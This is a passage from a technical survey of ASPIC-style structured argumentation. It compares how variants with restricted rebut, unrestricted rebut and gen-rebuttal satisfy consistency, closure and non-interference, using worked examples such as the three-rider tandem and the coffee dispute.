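In the quarrel, X becomes ({J₂, M₂}, ∅, ¬rain), since whoever uses it must stand by both John's and Mary's claims. Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction. A defender of the forecast can reply with this argument:

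- Z: (∅, {J₂, M₂}, ⊥)

Z is the objection that John and Mary cannot both be right. It has no commitments, so no argument can defeat it, and it defeats X whatever the preferences. The grounded extension therefore contains Z and W₂, which Z defends against X, and rain is among its conclusions. Z defeats neither J₂ nor M₂ individually, because believing only one of the speakers involves no contradiction.

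The same device simplifies consistency. Ordinary ASPIC+ has to find an attack on some defeasible step or premise behind a contradiction, and the attack has to be strong enough. D’Agostino and Modgil note that the proofs tacitly assume that an agent can construct all the arguments this may require, which is unrealistic because classical logic provides infinitely many. Their system makes three more modest assumptions:

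- An agent that constructs an argument also constructs its subarguments.
- The agent can relabel the fallible parts of an argument as commitments or suppositions.
- An agent with arguments for φ and ¬φ can combine them into an argument for ⊥.

These assumptions ensure that every admissible set has consistent conclusions, even if the ordering of arguments is not reasonable. In the budget example, multiplying reliabilities made all three attacks fail. Here an agent can suppose all three purchases and derive ⊥, so no admissible set can contain arguments for all three. Closure holds for the strict steps that the agent has actually taken.

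The definitions also change the effect of John's admission that he is unreliable. A critic can suppose J₄ without being committed to it and conclude that John is unreliable. This argument defeats J₄ but not itself, since it has no commitments. It does not count against J₂, because someone who believes John about the sugar need not believe him about his own reliability. So J₂ is available again, and the dispute about sugar returns to where it was before the admissions. For the same reason, the theory with only the rule ⇒ ¬d now has a stable extension.

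To prove non-interference, D’Agostino and Modgil need a further assumption about the agent's resources. If part of an argument shares no symbols with the rest or with the conclusion, the agent must be able either to derive ⊥ from that part or to reach the conclusion without it. Some proof systems for classical logic make this easy. The non-interference theorem covers complete extensions and allows undercuts, and crash resistance follows from it.

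Preferences must also meet two conditions. Adding unrelated information must not make an argument stronger and, if the theory has defeasible rules, must not make it weaker. The democratic comparison can break the first condition, as the padded argument shows. The elitist comparison can break the second, because adding a very weak unrelated rule lowers the rank of the whole argument. The theorem therefore gives no general guarantee for the usual ways of ranking arguments, although it does apply when all arguments are equally strong.

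Another drawback is that defeat now depends on what each side is committed to. The arguments and defeats therefore no longer form a graph of the kind Dung studied, and known results about such graphs need new proofs in this setting.

D'Agostino and Modgil suggest removing the conditions on preferences by changing how the system derives its strict inferences. With Dov Gabbay, they have developed a proof system for classical logic that never uses premises unrelated to the conclusion. In their earlier work on classical logic without defeasible rules, this proof system made the condition on preferences unnecessary, and they expect the same for Dialectical ASPIC+. It would not use "sugar" to derive "¬rain" from "¬rain", so nobody could construct the padded argument.

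## ASPIC+ without undercuts: preferred and stable semantics coincide

Under preferred semantics, the quarrel about coffee blocked the weather forecast only after both speakers had called themselves unreliable, and that required undercuts. Jesse Heyninck and Christian Straßer work out what happens without them in *Rationality and maximal consistent sets for a fragment of ASPIC+ without undercut* (2021). They keep restricted rebut and make four further choices:

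- There are no undercuts.
- Every premise is certain.
- A total preorder ranks the defeasible rules, so any two rules are comparable, though they may tie.
- Arguments compare by weakest link, so an argument is as strong as its lowest-ranked defeasible rule.

In their running example, Nicki and Mary are going to a garden party and have to bring a potato salad. Nicki thinks a good potato salad has pickles in it, but Mary is allergic to pickles, which matters more than taste. The host likes beer, so they plan to bring a bottle of Quadruple, and one should normally warn people about such a strong beer. The facts are "party" and "likes-beer", and the numbers give the strength of each rule:

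- party ⇒ pickles (1)
- party ⇒ ¬pickles (2)
- likes-beer ⇒ quadruple (1)
- quadruple ⇒ warn (1)

In the full story the host is also a connoisseur, so the rule about warnings does not apply. This is an undercut, which the fragment does not allow. Writing connoisseur ⇒ ¬warn instead would turn it into a rebuttal.

### Two conditions on the strict rules

As before, S ⊢ φ means that strict rules lead from the formulas in S to φ. The theorems require two conditions, which hold for every set of formulas Δ and all formulas φ and ψ:

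- S1: if Δ ∪ {ψ} ⊢ some contrary of φ, then Δ ∪ {φ} ⊢ some contrary of ψ.
- S2: if Δ ⊢ some contrary of φ, then Δ without φ also yields a contrary of φ.

Where the only conflicts are between a formula and its negation, S1 is a form of contraposition. If Δ and ψ together rule out φ, then Δ and φ together rule out ψ. S2 requires that if we can derive ¬φ with the help of φ, we can also derive it without φ.

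Without S1, consistency can fail, as in the example with the one-way rule married → ¬bachelor and stronger evidence for "bachelor". Each argument in that example uses only one defeasible rule, so the weakest-link and last-link principles give the same result.

S1 also rules out conflicts that run in one direction, like the attack of "guilty" on ∼guilty, the assumption that there is no proof of guilt. Suppose there are two defeasible rules and no strict ones:

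- ⇒ ∼guilty
- ∼guilty ⇒ guilty

The argument for "guilty" defeats the assumption it starts from, and therefore itself. The only preferred extension is empty and no stable extension exists, so the two semantics differ. To satisfy S1, ∼guilty would have to strictly imply something that conflicts with "guilty", which would undermine the purpose of a one-sided conflict.

Heyninck and Straßer object that very weak rules can overturn a strong conclusion in ASPIC+, because attacks by a contrary succeed regardless of preferences. Suppose there is a reason of strength 100 for p and a reason of strength 2 for ¬p, so the argument for p wins. Now add two rules of strength 1, one from ¬p to q and one from q to a contrary of p. The new argument extends the losing one with even weaker steps, yet it defeats the argument for p, so one preferred extension contains ¬p. In their own fragment, the success of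 every rebuttal depends on strength.

A rule set can satisfy S1 and still violate S2. Take every strict rule of classical logic that has at least one antecedent, but leave out rules such as → ¬(sugar ∧ ¬sugar), which state a theorem outright. Suppose there are no facts, only two presumptions:

- ⇒ rain (1)
- ⇒ sugar ∧ ¬sugar (2)

The second presumption implies everything, including its own negation, so no admissible set can contain it. It also implies "¬rain", and this argument defeats the argument for rain. "Rain" implies ¬(sugar ∧ ¬sugar), but that counterargument has strength 1 and fails. The preferred extension is therefore empty and there is no stable extension, so the contradictory presumption about coffee blocks the forecast without any undercut. Restoring the missing rules lets a strict argument defeat the contradiction.

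These truncated rules are closed under both transposition and contraposition. The conditions that guarantee consistency and closure in ASPIC+ therefore do not guarantee non-interference, even without undercuts. In practice S2 adds little to S1, because it follows from S1 whenever the strict rules yield at least one theorem. *Logic-Based Approaches to Formal Argumentation* (Arieli, Borg and colleagues, 2021) similarly splits its definition of a contrapositive logic into two conditions, a contraposition condition on non-empty sets of premises and the requirement that the negation of falsity be a theorem.

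### Which sets of rules correspond to extensions

When S1 and S2 hold, every preferred extension is stable. Since stable extensions are always preferred, the two semantics select exactly the same sets. The reason is easiest to see by asking which defeasible rules an extension uses. Leave priorities aside for now, take classical logic for the strict rules, and consider three defeasible rules:

- r₁: ⇒ p
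- r₂: p ⇒ q
- r₃: ⇒ ¬q

The rules r₁, r₂ and r₃ together lead to a contradiction, but any two of them are consistent. There are therefore three maximal consistent sets of rules: {r₁, r₂}, {r₁, r₃} and {r₂, r₃}. But there are only two preferred extensions. Both contain the argument for p, and one also contains an argument for q while the other contains an argument for ¬q.

The set {r₂, r₃} corresponds to no extension. Without r₁, p cannot be derived, so r₂ never applies and the only defeasible conclusions are ¬q and its logical consequences. The arguments for these conclusions form an admissible set, but it is not maximal, because the argument for p can be added. Accepting ¬q does not rule out p, because p ⇒ q is defeasible and does not contrapose.

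The remedy is to consider only triggered sets, in which the facts, the strict rules and the other rules in the set supply every rule's antecedents. Rules that trigger each other in a circle do not qualify, because no derivation can start. In the example, the consistent triggered sets that are maximal under set inclusion are {r₁, r₂} and {r₁, r₃}. Heyninck and Straßer prove that, without priorities, each such maximal set gives one preferred extension, consisting of all the arguments whose defeasible rules all belong to the set, and that every preferred extension arises in this way.

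The coincidence with stable semantics comes out of the same proof:

1. Let E be a preferred extension, and let Δ contain the defeasible rules that its arguments use. E's conclusions are consistent under the strict rules, so Δ is consistent.
2. Add triggered rules to Δ one at a time, skipping any that would create a contradiction, until no more fit. The result is a maximal set Θ.
3. Let F contain all the arguments that use only defeasible rules from Θ. Since Θ is consistent, no argument in F rebuts another.
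4. Take any argument B outside F, and follow it upwards from its premises to the first rule r that is not in Θ. Θ supplies r's antecedents, so the only thing that can have kept r out is that adding it would create a contradiction.
5. By S1, the facts and the conclusions of Θ, together with r's consequent, then imply a contrary of that consequent. By S2, they do so without it. F therefore contains an argument that rebuts B at r, where the step is defeasible.
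6. F thus defeats every argument outside it, which makes it stable. F also contains E. As a preferred extension, E cannot be part of a larger admissible set, so E and F are the same.

The third step would fail if there were undercuts. In the coffee quarrel, the rule for inferring from John's own statement that he is unreliable has the consequent ¬j. The formula ¬j contradicts nothing else in the theory, so the rule can belong to a consistent set, but the argument that uses the rule undercuts itself. Without undercuts, an argument can fail only because its conclusions conflict with other formulas, and contraposition then turns the conflict into a rebuttal.

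Naive extensions need not coincide with the preferred and stable ones, as the earlier example with the presumption p and the strict premise ¬p shows. They often do coincide in systems where only premises are fallible. Similar results hold for maximal consistent sets of assumptions in assumption-based argumentation.

Because the two semantics coincide, a program can also show that an argument belongs to a stable extension by finding an admissible set that contains it. The program then needs to consider only the attackers it encounters while building that set, whereas it would normally have to find a set that defeats every argument outside it. Both problems are still intractable in the worst case.

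### Adding priorities

The potato salad example has two maximal consistent sets of triggered rules. Both contain the two rules about beer, and they differ only in whether they include the rule for pickles or the rule against them. But the example has only one preferred extension, because the argument from Mary's allergy defeats the argument from Nicki's taste.

The test for picking out the right set compares sets of rules by strength. A set is as strong as its weakest rule, and the empty set counts as stronger than any other. A consistent, triggered set Δ passes if, for every triggered set Θ inconsistent with Δ, some triggered subset of Δ is inconsistent with Θ and at least as strong as Θ.

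The set without pickles satisfies the definition. Any challenge to it must include party ⇒ pickles and so has strength at most 1, while party ⇒ ¬pickles, which is in the set, is enough to answer the challenge with strength 2. The definition refers to a part of Δ because the beer rules, which are irrelevant to the dispute, reduce the strength of the whole set to 1. The set with pickles does not satisfy the definition, because party ⇒ ¬pickles challenges it with strength 2 and every part of it that conflicts with this rule includes party ⇒ pickles, and so has strength at most 1.

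The maximal sets that pass the test correspond exactly to the preferred extensions, which are again the stable ones. This result depends on the weakest-link principle, and under the last-link principle even non-interference can fail.

### Which postulates hold

Preferred and stable semantics satisfy direct consistency, indirect consistency and closure in the fragment whenever S1 and S2 hold. For non-interference, the strict rules must also be uniform, which means that if Γ′ is consistent and shares no atoms with Γ or φ, then Γ ⊢ φ holds exactly when Γ ∪ Γ′ ⊢ φ does. Classical logic has this property, and ASPIC Lite relied on it. The truncated version of classical logic above is not uniform, because "rain" implies ¬(sugar ∧ ¬sugar), but no strict rule derives that formula without premises.

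When all rules are equally strong, maximal consistent sets show why non-interference holds for classical logic. If two theories share no atoms, a consistent set of rules from one cannot contradict a consistent set from the other. Each maximal set for the merged theory therefore combines a maximal set from the first with a maximal set from the second. In the coffee example, one maximal set includes John's claim and the other Mary's, and both include the rule that leads from the forecast to rain. The theorem also covers ranked rules.

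Uniformity matters when both theories use the same logic. Heyninck and Straßer prove a corresponding result from S1 and S2 alone for the case where each theory has its own strict rules and the two sets of rules also share no atoms.

Stable semantics cannot crash here, because every theory has a preferred extension and every preferred extension is stable. Semi-stable semantics therefore selects the same extensions. Anyone who accepts the fragment and its conditions on strict rules need not choose among preferred, stable and semi-stable semantics.

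### Why grounded semantics fails

Grounded semantics satisfies consistency and closure in the fragment without undercuts, since Modgil and Prakken's theorem covers every complete extension. With classical strict rules, however, it violates non-interference. In the original example, a disagreement about coffee removes an unrelated forecast of rain from the grounded extension without any undercuts.

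The ideal and eager extensions also leave out the forecast. Because preferred and semi-stable semantics coincide here, both can contain only arguments that are in every preferred extension. Only John's and Mary's arguments could defend the forecast, and neither is in every preferred extension. So in this fragment non-interference excludes the semantics designed for caution but not the credulous ones. Someone can still be cautious by accepting only the conclusions that every preferred extension supports, which include the rain but not the sugar.

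Deleting inconsistent arguments restores the forecast under grounded semantics, and Heyninck and Straßer prove that it leaves the preferred and stable extensions unchanged. The rules that belong to every maximal consistent set have a largest subset whose rules are all triggered. Once the inconsistent arguments are deleted, and if all rules are equally strong, the grounded extension contains exactly the arguments whose defeasible rules all come from this subset. These are also exactly the arguments with no attackers, so no argument is included only because others defend it.

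The requirement that the shared rules be triggered matters in the earlier example of Brigt Rykkje, who is either Dutch or Norwegian and in both cases presumably likes ice skating. Suppose we add a rule that people who like skating usually own skates. Both maximal sets contain this rule, but they derive "likes skating" in different ways, so the shared rules alone don't trigger the new rule. Rykkje therefore owns skates according to every preferred extension, but not according to the grounded one.

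With priorities, even this description fails. Suppose that two official notices about a concert, each of strength 2, disagree about the day but agree that it will not be outdoors. Two rumours of strength 1 disagree about seating:

- ⇒ saturday ∧ ¬outdoors (2)
- ⇒ ¬saturday ∧ ¬outdoors (2)
- ⇒ outdoors ∧ ¬seats (1)
- ⇒ seats (1)

There are two preferred extensions, one for each notice. Both reject the third rule, which either notice defeats, and both accept the fourth. The rule ⇒ seats therefore belongs to every maximal set that passes the test for priorities, and it is always triggered because it has no antecedents. Yet the grounded extension contains only strict arguments. The third rule attacks the argument for seats, and neither notice can defend that argument under grounded semantics, because the notices defeat each other. Deleting inconsistent arguments would not change this, since every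 argument here is consistent.

### Other ways to satisfy all the postulates

*A Fully Rational Argumentation System for Preordered Defeasible Rules* (Heyninck and Straßer, 2019) presents an earlier system that uses grounded semantics instead. The system satisfies all four postulates, including non-interference, without deleting inconsistent arguments. It also drops the assumption that any two rules are comparable, which Heyninck and Straßer consider unrealistic when agents do not know how every pair of rules compares or when different agents rank the rules differently. It relies on a generalised form of unrestricted rebut, so its guarantees do not extend to preferred or stable semantics.

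Cramer and Friese have since shown that a credulous semantics can satisfy consistency, closure, non-interference and crash resistance together when undercuts are allowed. Their system combines the same form of rebuttal with a version of preferred semantics that tracks support through strict rules. Like the 2021 fragment, it assumes a total ordering, in this case of the arguments.

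## Three riders on a tandem: allowing attacks on the conclusions of strict rules

Most of the guarantees so far depend on restricted rebut, which lets an argument attack a conclusion only if a defeasible rule produced it. *Preferences and Unrestricted Rebut* (Caminada, Modgil and Oren, 2014) objects that this forces people to claim more than they know. In its example, John says that Bob will attend conferences A and I this year because both have accepted his papers. Mary replies that this is impossible because Bob's budget of £1,000 covers only one foreign trip.

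- → accepted-A
- → accepted-I
- → budget
- accepted-A ⇒ goes-A
- accepted-I ⇒ goes-I
- budget ⇒ ¬both
- goes-A, goes-I → both, together with its transpositions ¬both, goes-I → ¬goes-A and ¬both, goes-A → ¬goes-I

John's conclusion, "both", comes from a strict rule, so Mary's argument for "¬both" cannot attack it under restricted rebut. John's argument does defeat Mary's, because her conclusion comes from a defeasible rule. To answer John, Mary has to use one of the transposed rules and argue either that Bob will go to I and therefore not to A, or that he will go to A and therefore not to I. But she doesn't know which trip Bob will skip.

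Under restricted rebut, only those two longer arguments defeat John's, so any admissible set that contains Mary's argument for "¬both" must also contain one of them. Under unrestricted rebut, Mary's argument defeats John's directly and forms an admissible set by itself.

Caminada and colleagues argue that speakers in a dialogue should not have to commit themselves to things they have insufficient reason to believe. They accept that restricted rebut is less of a problem in ASPIC+, which computes what follows from a fixed set of rules and does not represent speakers or their commitments. Cramer and Bhadra add that a 2018 experiment by Zhe Yu, Kang Xu and Beishui Liao supports the view that people find unrestricted rebut natural. Among earlier systems, Prakken and Sartor's system and the argumentation version of Nute's defeasible logic used forms of unrestricted rebut, while Pollock's 1995 system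 used a form of restricted rebut.

### A fifth extension

Caminada uses an example from his work with Yining Wu to show the problem with simply replacing restricted rebut with unrestricted rebut. John, Mary and Suzy all want to ride a tandem, but it has only two seats.

- → john-wants
- → mary-wants
- → suzy-wants
- john-wants ⇒ john (John will be on the tandem)
- mary-wants ⇒ mary
- suzy-wants ⇒ suzy
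- mary, suzy → ¬john
- john, suzy → ¬mary
- john, mary → ¬suzy

The last three rules are transpositions of one another, so the strict rules meet the conditions of the ASPIC+ theorem. There are nine arguments:

- A₁: → john-wants
- A₂: → mary-wants
- A₃: → suzy-wants
- A₄: A₁ ⇒ john
- A₅: A₂ ⇒ mary
- A₆: A₃ ⇒ suzy
- A₇: A₅, A₆ → ¬john
- A₈: A₄, A₆ → ¬mary
- A₉: A₄, A₅ → ¬suzy

There are no preferences. Under restricted rebut, A₇ defeats A₄ and therefore also A₈ and A₉, which contain A₄. Similarly, A₈ defeats A₅, A₇ and A₉, and A₉ defeats A₆, A₇ and A₈. Unrestricted rebut keeps these defeats and adds three: A₄ defeats A₇, A₅ defeats A₈, and A₆ defeats A₉. The complete extensions are as follows.

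| On the tandem | Accepted besides A₁, A₂ and A₃ | Restricted rebut | Unrestricted rebut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and Suzy | A₅, A₆, A₇ | yes | yes |
| John and Suzy | A₄, A₆, A₈ | yes | yes |
| John and Mary | A₄, A₅, A₉ | yes | yes |
| undecided | none | yes | yes |
| all three | A₄, A₅, A₆ | no | yes |

The first four extensions are consistent and closed. The fifth accepts that all three people ride the tandem, which has only two seats. It violates closure because it accepts "john" and "mary" but not "¬suzy", and it violates indirect consistency because adding "¬suzy" would contradict "suzy". It satisfies direct consistency, as every conflict-free set does under unrestricted rebut without preferences. This is because if two arguments have contradictory conclusions, at least one of them is defeasible, and the other defeats it.

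The fifth extension is also preferred, stable and semi-stable, since its members defeat A₇, A₈ and A₉, the only arguments outside it. In the dialogue about Bob, unrestricted rebut likewise allows an inconsistent preferred extension, with the conclusions that Bob will go to A, that he will go to I, and that he will not go to both.

### Defence that does not go round in circles

In the fifth extension, only A₄ defends A₄ against A₇. A₇ concludes that there is no room for John because Mary and Suzy have the seats, and the only reply is the original claim that John will be on the tandem.

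Baroni and Giacomin's concept of strong admissibility excludes such replies. A set E is strongly admissible if every argument A in E is defended by some strongly admissible subset of E that does not contain A. Each step of this recursive definition moves to a smaller set, so in a finite graph every line of defence ends in arguments that have no defeaters.

The set {A₁, A₂, A₃} is strongly admissible because its members have no defeaters, so even the empty set defends them. The set with all three riders is not strongly admissible, because only A₄ defends A₄ against A₇. But the three sensible seatings are not strongly admissible either. If Mary and Suzy ride, for example, only A₇ defends A₇ against A₄.

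The grounded extension is the largest strongly admissible set. Under unrestricted rebut, it satisfies consistency and closure if the strict rules are consistent and closed under transposition. To prove closure, Caminada and colleagues use strong defeat. An argument C strongly defeats an argument B if C defeats B and B does not defeat C. They show that every stage in the construction of the grounded extension stays the same if defence requires strong defeat.

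A sketch without preferences shows how this helps:

1. Suppose that the grounded extension contains arguments for all the antecedents of a strict rule, and that B attacks the rule's conclusion.
2. At least one of the antecedents has a defeasible argument, A, since otherwise the conclusion would be strict and B could not attack it.
3. By transposition, B and the arguments for the other antecedents combine into an argument D against A's conclusion. D defeats A.
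4. The grounded extension therefore contains an argument C that strongly defeats D.
5. If C attacked only D's final conclusion, D would defeat C in return. The exception is a strict C, but then C can replace A as the argument for that antecedent.
6. C cannot attack the accepted arguments inside D, because the grounded extension is conflict-free. So C attacks B.

The grounded extension thus defends the conclusion of the strict rule against B. The fifth tandem extension fails at the fourth step because it contains no argument that strongly defeats A₇. Its only argument that defeats A₇ is A₄, and A₇ defeats A₄ in return.

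### Orderings that ASPIC− allows

ASPIC−, the system that Caminada and colleagues proposed in 2014, combines unrestricted rebut with preferences under grounded semantics. It requires a total preorder on the defeasible rules. Users can choose the weakest-link or last-link principle, and elitist or democratic comparison. Caminada and Amgoud's earlier result for unrestricted rebut covered only the empty ordering. That ordering produces the same defeats as a total preorder in which all rules tie, because neither makes any defeasible argument weaker than another.

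An ordering between these two extremes can break closure. Suppose John's and Mary's claims to a seat are equally strong, but neither is comparable to Suzy's. ASPIC− uses the version of the elitist comparison in which one set of rules is at most as strong as another if some rule in the first is at most as strong as every rule in the second.

A₇ uses Mary's rule and Suzy's. It is at most as strong as A₄ because Mary's rule ties with John's. The reverse does not hold, because John's rule is not comparable with Suzy's. A₇ is therefore strictly weaker than A₄ and does not defeat it. A₈ does not defeat A₅ for the same reason. A₆ and A₉ are incomparable, so they defeat each other.

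The grounded extension is then {A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄, A₅}. Its conclusions include that John and Mary are on the tandem, but not that Suzy is off it. A total ordering prevents this. In this example, a comparison that starts from "strictly weaker" also prevents it, because no rule is strictly weaker than another, so every attack succeeds.

### Attacking several conclusions at once

If its strict rules include classical logic, ASPIC− still allows a disagreement about sugar in coffee to block an unrelated weather forecast. An argument X derives "¬rain" from "sugar" and "¬sugar" and defeats the argument for rain, and no argument in the grounded extension defeats X. X is obviously faulty, but ordinary unrestricted rebut can only target a single conclusion, and neither "sugar" nor "¬sugar" is untenable by itself.

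Heyninck and Straßer solve this problem in ASPIC⊖ by allowing an argument to attack several conclusions together. Argument A gen-rebuts a defeasible argument B if A concludes ¬(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ), where φ₁, …, φₙ are conclusions of subarguments of B. A doesn't need to conclude that any particular φᵢ is false.

In classical logic, a strict argument without premises establishes ¬(sugar ∧ ¬sugar). This argument gen-rebuts X and cannot be defeated by any argument, so it belongs to the grounded extension and defends the forecast. Ordinary unrestricted rebut would not permit this attack, because no step in X concludes "sugar ∧ ¬sugar". The attack works much like the reply in Dialectical ASPIC+ that John and Mary cannot both be right, but it doesn't require a distinction between commitments and suppositions.

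Gen-rebuttal also gives Mary more freedom in the dialogue about Bob. Suppose John argues that Bob will go to A and to I and will therefore be away for two weeks. Mary's argument for ¬(goes-A ∧ goes-I) attacks John's argument even though he never stated the conjunction.

With a total ordering and the weakest-link principle, the grounded semantics of ASPIC⊖ satisfies direct and indirect consistency, closure and non-interference. Crash resistance follows under weak conditions on the strict rules. The strict rules must be closed under transposition and chaining, and must allow the inference from p and ¬(p ∧ q) to ¬q. Non-interference also requires them to be uniform, as in the fragment without undercuts. Classical logic has all these properties. ASPIC⊖ does not include undercuts, so its theorem does not cover the example of the two witnesses who call themselves unreliable.

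Heyninck and Straßer later extended the result to rules that are not all comparable. In their example, a soldier receives commands from a captain, a general and a priest. The general's commands outrank the captain's, but the soldier cannot rank the priest's commands against either. For such orderings, they replace weakest link with strict left-pointed dominance. A rule in an argument is minimal if no other rule in that argument is strictly weaker. Under this principle, argument A is weaker than argument B if A is defeasible and, for every minimal rule in B, A has a minimal rule that is strictly weaker.

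Their theorem covers any transitive comparison that depends only on which defeasible rules the arguments use and meets three conditions:

- If A is weaker than B, adding defeasible rules to A leaves it weaker than B.
- If A is weaker than B, A is also weaker than any argument that uses only some of B's defeasible rules.
- If A combined with B is weaker than C, and A combined with C is weaker than B, then A is weaker than B combined with C.

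The tandem ordering in which Suzy's claim is incomparable with the others violates the third condition. Suzy's argument combined with John's is weaker than Mary's, and Suzy's combined with Mary's is weaker than John's, but Suzy's argument alone is not weaker than John's and Mary's combined. Under strict left-pointed dominance, none of these arguments is weaker than another, so all the attacks succeed and the grounded extension is {A₁, A₂, A₃}.

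Gen-rebuttal does not repair preferred semantics, because A₄ can still defend itself against A₇. Heyninck and Straßer therefore keep to grounded semantics, which can omit useful conclusions. Each of the three sensible seatings has two people on the tandem, so with classical logic each supports the conclusion that at least two of the three will ride. Grounded semantics does not accept this conclusion, because it accepts none of the arguments for someone riding.

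### Recording which arguments support which

The fifth tandem extension accepts A₄ and A₅, the arguments for John and Mary, but rejects A₉, which follows from them by a strict rule. The graph of defeats does not show this inference. Deductive ASPIC−, which Cramer and Bhadra introduced in 2020, adds the information that A₄ and A₅ jointly support A₉.

Cramer and Bhadra then translate the support into defeats by adding artificial arguments, as in the construction that Blümel adapted for weak admissibility. For the step from A₅ and A₆ to A₇, one artificial argument defeats A₆. It represents the reasoning that if Mary is on the tandem and "¬john" is false, Suzy cannot be on it. An extension that contains A₆ must defend it by accepting either A₇ or another artificial argument, which represents the rejection of A₅. The set with all three riders can accept neither, because A₇ conflicts with A₄ and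 the set accepts A₅. They prove that only the three sensible seatings remain as preferred extensions.

Their general proof of closure overlooks strict rules without antecedents, the error that Cramer and Friese found in 2026. The omission does no harm in the tandem example, where no argument counts against the facts about what people want. But in the budget example, the fact → z was enough to break closure.

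### How Deductive ASPIC⊖ labels arguments

Cramer and Friese's own system, Deductive ASPIC⊖, combines gen-rebuttal with joint support. It changes the definition of preferred semantics instead of adding artificial arguments. A labelling marks every argument as IN (accepted), OUT (rejected) or UNDEC (undecided) under certain rules.

An argument A is legally OUT in either of two cases:

- An accepted argument defeats A.
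- A and some other arguments jointly support an argument that is OUT, all the other supporters are IN, and none of them is weaker than A.

The second case applies a strict rule backwards, as transposition does. The full definition extends this to any finite chain of strict steps, provided that an accepted argument defeats the last argument in the chain. Without that requirement, every argument in an endless chain could be labelled as rejected with no attack to start the rejection.

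An argument A is legally IN if all its defeaters are OUT and it passes a test for each argument Y that it helps to support. The test applies only where no other supporter of Y is weaker than A:

- If Y is IN, A passes.
- If Y is UNDEC, at least one other supporter must be OUT or UNDEC.
- If Y is OUT, another supporter must be OUT, or at least two others must be UNDEC.

In an admissible labelling, every argument that is IN is legally IN, an argument is OUT if and only if it is legally OUT, and all strict arguments are IN. An admissible labelling is preferred if no other admissible labelling has all the same arguments IN and at least one more.

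On the tandem, with all three claims equally strong, one can build a preferred labelling as follows:

1. The strict arguments A₁, A₂ and A₃ are IN.
2. Label A₄ IN, so that John rides. A₄ defeats A₇, so A₇ is OUT. If everything else is UNDEC, this is already an admissible labelling.
3. A₅ and A₆ jointly support A₇, which is OUT. Neither is legally IN yet, because the only other supporter of A₇ is UNDEC. To accept one of them, a labelling has to reject the other.
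4. Label A₅ IN, so that Mary rides too. A₇ is OUT and its other supporter is now IN, so A₆ must be OUT.
5. A₅ defeats A₈, so A₈ is OUT.
6. A₄ and A₅ are both IN and jointly support A₉. They can remain legally IN only if A₉ is IN. This is possible because all its defeaters, A₆, A₇ and A₈, are OUT.

In the result, John and Mary are accepted as riders, and it follows that Suzy is not on the tandem. The other two sensible seatings arise in the same way.

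Suppose a labelling accepts A₄, A₅ and A₆ together. A₅ defeats A₈, so A₈ must be OUT. But A₄ and A₆ jointly support A₈, and A₆ is IN, so A₄ is legally OUT. Since A₄ cannot be both IN and OUT, no admissible labelling has all three people riding the tandem.

Preferences first determine which gen-rebuttals succeed as defeats. They then limit the backward reasoning so that accepting a weaker argument never forces the rejection of a stronger one. Suppose Suzy's claim is stronger than John's and Mary's, which are equally strong. A₉ depends on both of those weaker claims, so it is too weak to defeat A₆. Accepting both John and Mary would require A₆ to be OUT, but neither a defeat nor a support can make it OUT, because every other supporter is weaker. Suzy therefore rides in every preferred labelling, with either John or Mary.

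### What the theorem requires

Cramer and Friese prove direct and indirect consistency, closure, non-interference and crash resistance for this version of preferred semantics. Their result covers undercuts, which succeed regardless of preferences. Heyninck and Straßer's earlier result for preferred semantics excluded undercuts and relied on restricted rebut.

The theorem requires a total preorder on the defeasible rules and compares arguments by elitist weakest link, so it does not cover last link, democratic comparisons or incomparable rules. One reason for wanting comparability is that the definition of "legally IN" applies its test on a strict step to an accepted argument only if that argument is at most as strong as every other supporter. A total preorder guarantees that any finite group of supporters contains such an argument. If two supporters were incomparable, the test might apply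 to neither, and a labelling could then accept both without accepting the conclusion.

The strict rules must also come from a consistent set of axioms and a logic in which negation and conjunction behave classically. A user must therefore add the axiom ¬(john ∧ mary ∧ suzy) instead of just the rule mary, suzy → ¬john. The logic then allows an argument against any one of the three riders from the other two. The logic must also ensure that if two sets of formulas share no atoms and each can be true, both can be true together.

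The example of the two unreliable witnesses shows how the system satisfies non-interference when there are undercuts. The arguments in which John and Mary call themselves unreliable still undercut themselves, so John's and Mary's statements about the coffee remain UNDEC. But the strict argument for ¬(sugar ∧ ¬sugar) makes X OUT. The forecast therefore no longer needs John's or Mary's argument to defend it against X, and every preferred extension accepts that it will rain.

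### Meeting the postulates by changing the semantics

Researchers usually keep Dung's semantics fixed and ask which rules and attacks produce acceptable conclusions. Cramer and Friese instead write closure into the semantics. If all the supporters of an argument are IN but the argument is not, the weakest supporter is not legally IN. The proof of closure is therefore only a few lines long, and satisfying closure is little evidence that the system's labels are otherwise sensible. Non-interference is stronger evidence, since none of the label rules is stated in terms of atoms or unrelated theories, and its proof is much longer.

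A graph of defeats does not contain enough information to give the right answer in every case, which is a reply to the objection that this repair is ad hoc. Suppose that John, Mary and Suzy have accepted invitations to a party, so each will presumably come. According to each of three rumours, a different one of them will be the only person to stay away. The user declares that any two rumours contradict each other, and that each rumour contradicts the presumption that the person it is about will come. The only strict rules are that the three have accepted.

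The arguments in the party example defeat one another in the same pattern as those in the tandem example under unrestricted rebut. The three presumptions take the places of A₄, A₅ and A₆, and the rumours take those of A₇, A₈ and A₉. It is reasonable to believe that all three people will come to the party. If a semantics depends only on the defeat graph and allows this conclusion, it must also allow the conclusion that all three ride the tandem.

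Any solution therefore has to use information about the strict rules. Restricted rebut uses this information in building the graph. It leaves out the defeats of A₇, A₈ and A₉ by A₄, A₅ and A₆, because strict rules produced the conclusions under attack, but keeps the corresponding defeats in the party example. Cramer and Friese keep the defeats in both examples and use the information when they evaluate the graph. In this respect their method seems to me no more ad hoc than restricted rebut.

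This approach means giving up the general results that exist for Dung's graphs. Cramer and Friese design their semantics to agree with ordinary preferred semantics when no argument supports another. When there are supports, they have to prove again that every framework has a preferred labelling. They also define a grounded version and show that each framework has exactly one grounded labelling. They state that the grounded version satisfies consistency and closure, but leave non-interference and crash resistance for future work.

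The new semantics only partly resolves the original complaint about Bob's budget. One admissible labelling accepts Mary's claim that Bob will not go to both conferences and leaves each trip undecided, which is her position. But this labelling is not preferred, because choosing a trip enlarges it. Every preferred extension that contains Mary's argument also determines which conference Bob will miss.

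## Assumption-based argumentation when assumptions can be derived

Cramer and Friese built closure into the semantics, so that anyone who accepts the antecedents of a strict rule must also accept its consequent. Since the 1990s, assumption-based argumentation (ABA) has similarly required an acceptable set of assumptions to include every assumption that follows from it. This requirement makes no difference in many frameworks, but when rules can derive assumptions, it can leave a semantics with no extensions.

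### Rules, assumptions and contraries

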